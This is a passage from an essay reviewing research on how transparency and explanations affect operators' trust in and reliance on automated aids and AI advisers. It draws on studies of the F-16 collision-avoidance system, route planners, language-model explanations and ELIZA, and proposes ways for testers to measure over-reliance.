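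Another weakness of counting acceptances is that operators may accept advice they already agreed with. Max Schemmer and colleagues addressed this in 2023 by asking people to answer before they saw the advice. They then calculated how often people switched when they were wrong and the adviser was right, and how often people kept their answer when they were right and the adviser was wrong. A display that raises the first rate but lowers the second makes people more compliant, but not necessarily better at judging the advice.

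### The evidence behind the tenet

Zacharias and colleagues wrote that current research supports the idea that the more accurately people understand a system's decision-making, the more they will trust it. This claim concerns how much people trust a system, not whether they trust it when they should. Some of the research they cite shows why the difference matters.

"Cognitive Congruence and Transparency as a Condition of Trust in Autonomous Systems" cites a 2003 paper by Mary Dzindolet and colleagues as a case of effective transparency. Students looked at slides of terrain and, with advice from an automated aid, decided whether a camouflaged soldier was present. They first assumed the aid was reliable. After seeing it make mistakes, they distrusted even a reliable aid, unless the researchers had explained why it might err (for example, shadows can look like a person). The explanation increased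 trust and reliance even when the aid did not deserve the trust.

So the explanation reduced under-reliance on a good aid and increased over-reliance on a poor one. This is unsurprising because it described the aid in general and gave no information about individual slides. It made the aid's mistakes seem understandable but didn't help students spot new ones.

*Building Trust in a Human-Robot Team with Automatically Generated Explanations* (Wang, Pynadath and Hill, 2015), which the book also cites, addresses the problem that human-robot teams had often not improved as robots became more capable. The follow-up, *Trust Calibration within a Human-Robot Team* (2016), tested explanations that a simulated robot generated of its decisions. The robot scouted buildings and told its human teammate whether they were safe to enter. Explanations improved both trust and team performance, although the effect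 depended on what they contained. This is better support for the tenet because the researchers recorded what people did as well as what they said, and each explanation concerned the decision at hand.

*An Experimental Study of the Effect of Transparency on Pilot Trust* (Ho, 2014) is about a program that recommends where to land in an emergency. Pilots trusted the program more when it gave the reasons for its recommendation. In a related NASA experiment, 12 airline pilots used a program that recommended airports for diverted aircraft. When the program was more transparent, they trusted it more and were less likely to check its recommendations. Checking less saves time if the program is right, but makes its mistakes harder to catch.

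### Fighter pilots and a system that takes the controls

The book's remaining example is the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto-GCAS) on the F-16. When a pilot is about to fly into the ground, often because they are disoriented or have passed out, the system takes control, pulls the aircraft up and hands control back. Pilots can switch it off, so it protects only those who trust it enough to leave it on.

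In *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System*, Lyons, Ho and colleagues (2015) interviewed 15 test pilots about the system. The pilots cared most that it did not interfere when it wasn't needed. Its developers had achieved this by asking pilots to fly towards terrain and pull up at the limit of their comfort. The developers then set the system to act only after that point, but while a hard pull-up would still clear the ground.

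The test pilots' second reason for trusting the system was that they had seen it work reliably in tests. They also liked a pair of arrows on their display that move towards each other as the danger grows and meet when the system is about to act. Finally, they recognised the manoeuvre, a wings-level pull-up at five times the force of gravity, because their training had taught them to do the same.

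The system therefore partly meets both halves of the tenet. The arrows provide transparency about when the system will act, but not about how it reached its decision. The system also has strategic conformance, because its familiar manoeuvre and its timing resemble what a pilot would do. The interviews can't show how much each contributed, because every pilot flew with both, but the first two reasons the pilots gave were about performance.

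The study the book cites on this system surveyed 142 operational pilots, only about 12% of whom had experienced an activation. The rest had to judge the system by training, reputation and what colleagues told them. *A Longitudinal Field Study of Auto-GCAS Acceptance and Trust* (Ho, Sadler and colleagues, 2017) describes interviews with F-16 pilots that covered such stories and the system's reputation. These pilots generally received the system well. According to Air University's *performance wing team researches human machine trust*, Joseph Lyons said that pilots had not liked it at first, and that it had saved four of them since 2014. These rescues may have persuaded more pilots to trust the system than any display could.

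None of this shows whether pilots rely on the system correctly. They can't accept or reject its advice, because it acts when there is no time left to decide. Pilots would under-rely on it by switching it off, and over-rely on it by flying lower or more aggressively in the belief that it will always save them. Lyons and colleagues warned that the arrows could encourage such flying by showing pilots exactly how close they are to the limit. An air force could check this by comparing how late pilots pull up on their own before and after it installs the arrows.

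### Varying how much the operator sees

In 2016, Joseph Mercado and colleagues published an experiment on levels of agent transparency. Participants directed unmanned vehicles, and for each mission a software agent recommended a plan and a second choice. The recommended plan was wrong in three of eight missions because of outside information, such as the commander's intent. Participants saw the agent's basic plan alone, the plan with its reasoning, or the plan with its reasoning, its predictions and their uncertainty.

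Participants' performance and trust both rose with each level of transparency, while their workload and response times did not. This is close to what we would expect from the tenet, and the study's design may explain why. When the agent was wrong, participants had the information it lacked, so seeing its reasons let them notice that it had left something out.

More information does not always help. Julia Wright and colleagues (2016) had participants guide a convoy with a route-planning agent that was right 66% of the time. When the agent gave its reasons, participants made better decisions and followed its bad advice less often. When the researchers added more detail, including the age of the agent's information, performance fell and over-reliance rose again. The age of a report ought to be useful, as it would be for the aircraft avoiding ice, but participants had to work out for themselves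 what it meant for the route while other tasks competed for their attention. A designer would probably do better to lower the system's stated confidence as a report gets older and let operators look up the age if they want it.

A systematic review by Koen van de Merwe, Steven Mallam and Salman Nazir, first published in 2022, covered 17 experiments on safety-critical tasks and found that transparency had promising effects on performance and situation awareness without adding mental workload. Reviews of AI explanations more generally are less encouraging. In a 2022 meta-analysis, Schemmer and colleagues found that people made better decisions with an AI that came with explanations than with no AI, but no better than with an AI that gave only its prediction. The larger meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues also found that explanations made no significant difference to team performance. Trust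 does seem to rise with explainability, however. A 2025 meta-analysis of 90 studies by Zahra Atf and Peter Lewis found a moderate positive correlation between the two.

These results resemble those of the invented display, which increased trust without improving judgement. The operator displays may have done better because they showed trained participants facts about a situation to compare with their own information. Many explanations of AI predictions only highlight the words or pixels that influenced the model, and these highlights look much the same whether the prediction is right or wrong.

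### Explanations that make wrong advice more acceptable

In 2021, Gagan Bansal and colleagues tested whether explanations help people rely on an AI when they should. People judged whether reviews were positive or negative and answered questions from a law school admission test, with help from an AI that was about as accurate as they were. Some saw only the AI's answer and its confidence, while others also saw an explanation. The AI's help improved people's results, but the explanations did not improve them further. They made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether it was right or wrong.

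People may not read explanations closely when doing so takes as much effort as solving the problem. Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) tested this with mazes in which an AI suggested the exit. Explanations reduced over-reliance when they made the answer much easier to check than to find, for example by marking the path through a difficult maze. They did not help when checking was no easier than solving. An aircraft's operator can quickly check the explanation "this route leaves 2.3 kg of fuel and the limit is 2 kg", but would find "this route is safest" hard to check.

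Another remedy is to make people think before they can follow the advice. Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos (2021) had 199 people choose which ingredient to replace in a meal to reduce its carbohydrates. Some had to decide before they saw the AI's suggestion, some had to wait for it, and some saw it only if they asked. These arrangements reduced over-reliance compared with showing the suggestion and an explanation straight away, but did not eliminate it.

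People gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most, so a customer who chose a display by asking users would probably reject the most effective ones. The designs mainly helped people who enjoy effortful thinking. The delay they add would also be unacceptable in some jobs, such as air traffic control, but a commander approving tomorrow's missions has time to write down a plan before seeing the software's. Schemmer and colleagues' measure also makes people answer before they see the system's advice, so it may show less over-reliance than a tester would find in normal use.

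Language models make the problem harder because they can write a fluent argument for any answer. In 2025, Sunnie Kim and colleagues published an experiment in which 308 people answered questions with a language model's help. People relied more on the model's answers when it explained them, whether the answers were correct or not. They relied less on incorrect answers when the model gave sources or when its explanation contained contradictions.

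Sources help because a reader can check them. Contradictions are a less dependable warning of errors. Li and colleagues found that models' incorrect reasoning was almost as coherent as their correct reasoning, and training a model to write more consistently may remove the contradictions without removing the errors.

Mark Steyvers and colleagues (2025) compared how likely a model's answers were to be right with how likely people thought they were. People overestimated the model's accuracy when they read its ordinary explanations. Longer explanations made them more confident, even though the answers were no more accurate. When the researchers changed the wording to reflect the model's internal confidence, people's estimates moved closer to the truth. A designer can therefore improve calibration by having explanations express uncertainty when the model's confidence is low, without adding more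 explanation.

The models in these experiments were less accurate than current ones. With a more accurate model, accepting all the advice does less harm on average, as it did in the example with 90% good advice. But operators then see fewer errors to learn from, so they may need to practise in a simulator with errors added.

### Systems that seem human

People can also overestimate a system because it behaves like a person. Zacharias and colleagues give the example of ELIZA, a program that Joseph Weizenbaum wrote in the 1960s to imitate a psychotherapist. It searched what the user typed for certain patterns and rearranged the words into a reply. If someone mentioned their mother, it might ask them to say more about their family. Weizenbaum later wrote that his secretary, who had watched him work on ELIZA for months and knew it was a program, asked him to leave the room so that she could talk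 to it in private.

Similar effects occur with machines that do more. In a 2014 experiment by Adam Waytz, Joy Heafner and Nicholas Epley, people in a driving simulator used a car that steered and braked for itself. For some of them, the car also had a name, a gender and a voice. These people trusted the car more than those who used it without these features, although it was no more reliable.

Zacharias's 2016 slides and the 2019 book both warn designers about systems that seem too human-like, but they describe the effect on transparency in opposite ways. According to the slides, making a system too human-like reduces its transparency. The book describes a system that appears too human-like as having "too much transparency".

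The slides' version fits the book's definition, under which a system is transparent if its reasoning and actions are intelligible and obvious to the human. ELIZA's users didn't know that it was matching patterns, and a page earlier the book uses ELIZA to show what happens when transparency is missing. The later phrase makes sense only if "transparent" means an interface so natural that people stop noticing the machine. Designers sometimes use the word that way, but a contractor who followed the phrase literally might respond to over-attribution by showing operators less of the system's reasoning, which would make the over-attribution worse.

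The warning is in tension with congruence, because an operator who notices that a system approaches problems as a person does may overestimate the likeness. For example, an automated mission planner might sort threats into the same categories as an experienced officer and discuss them in the same terms. The officer would also notice that a village on the route is holding a festival and that the map is out of date. An operator may expect the same of the planner, but it has no data on festivals and no way to detect that its map is out of date.

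Designers can partly avoid this by separating how a system reasons from how it presents itself. A planner can use an officer's categories without having a name, a face or a conversational voice. The book quotes the computer scientist Toby Walsh's proposal that designers should make autonomous systems hard to mistake for anything else and have them identify themselves at the start of any interaction. That would prevent outright deception, but it may do little about over-attribution, since Weizenbaum's secretary over-attributed without being deceived.

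A tester can also count decisions to measure over-attribution. Two groups of operators get the same advice from the same planner, one through a plain display and the other through a named assistant that talks like a colleague. The tester includes cases that any officer would handle easily but the planner cannot, such as the festival. If the second group accepts more of the bad advice on these cases without accepting more of the good advice elsewhere, the customer should do without the assistant. Congruence needs the same test, with one planner that uses an officer's categories and one that does not, because a familiar way of reasoning could lead operators to trust the planner on cases it was never built to handle, even without the assistant.
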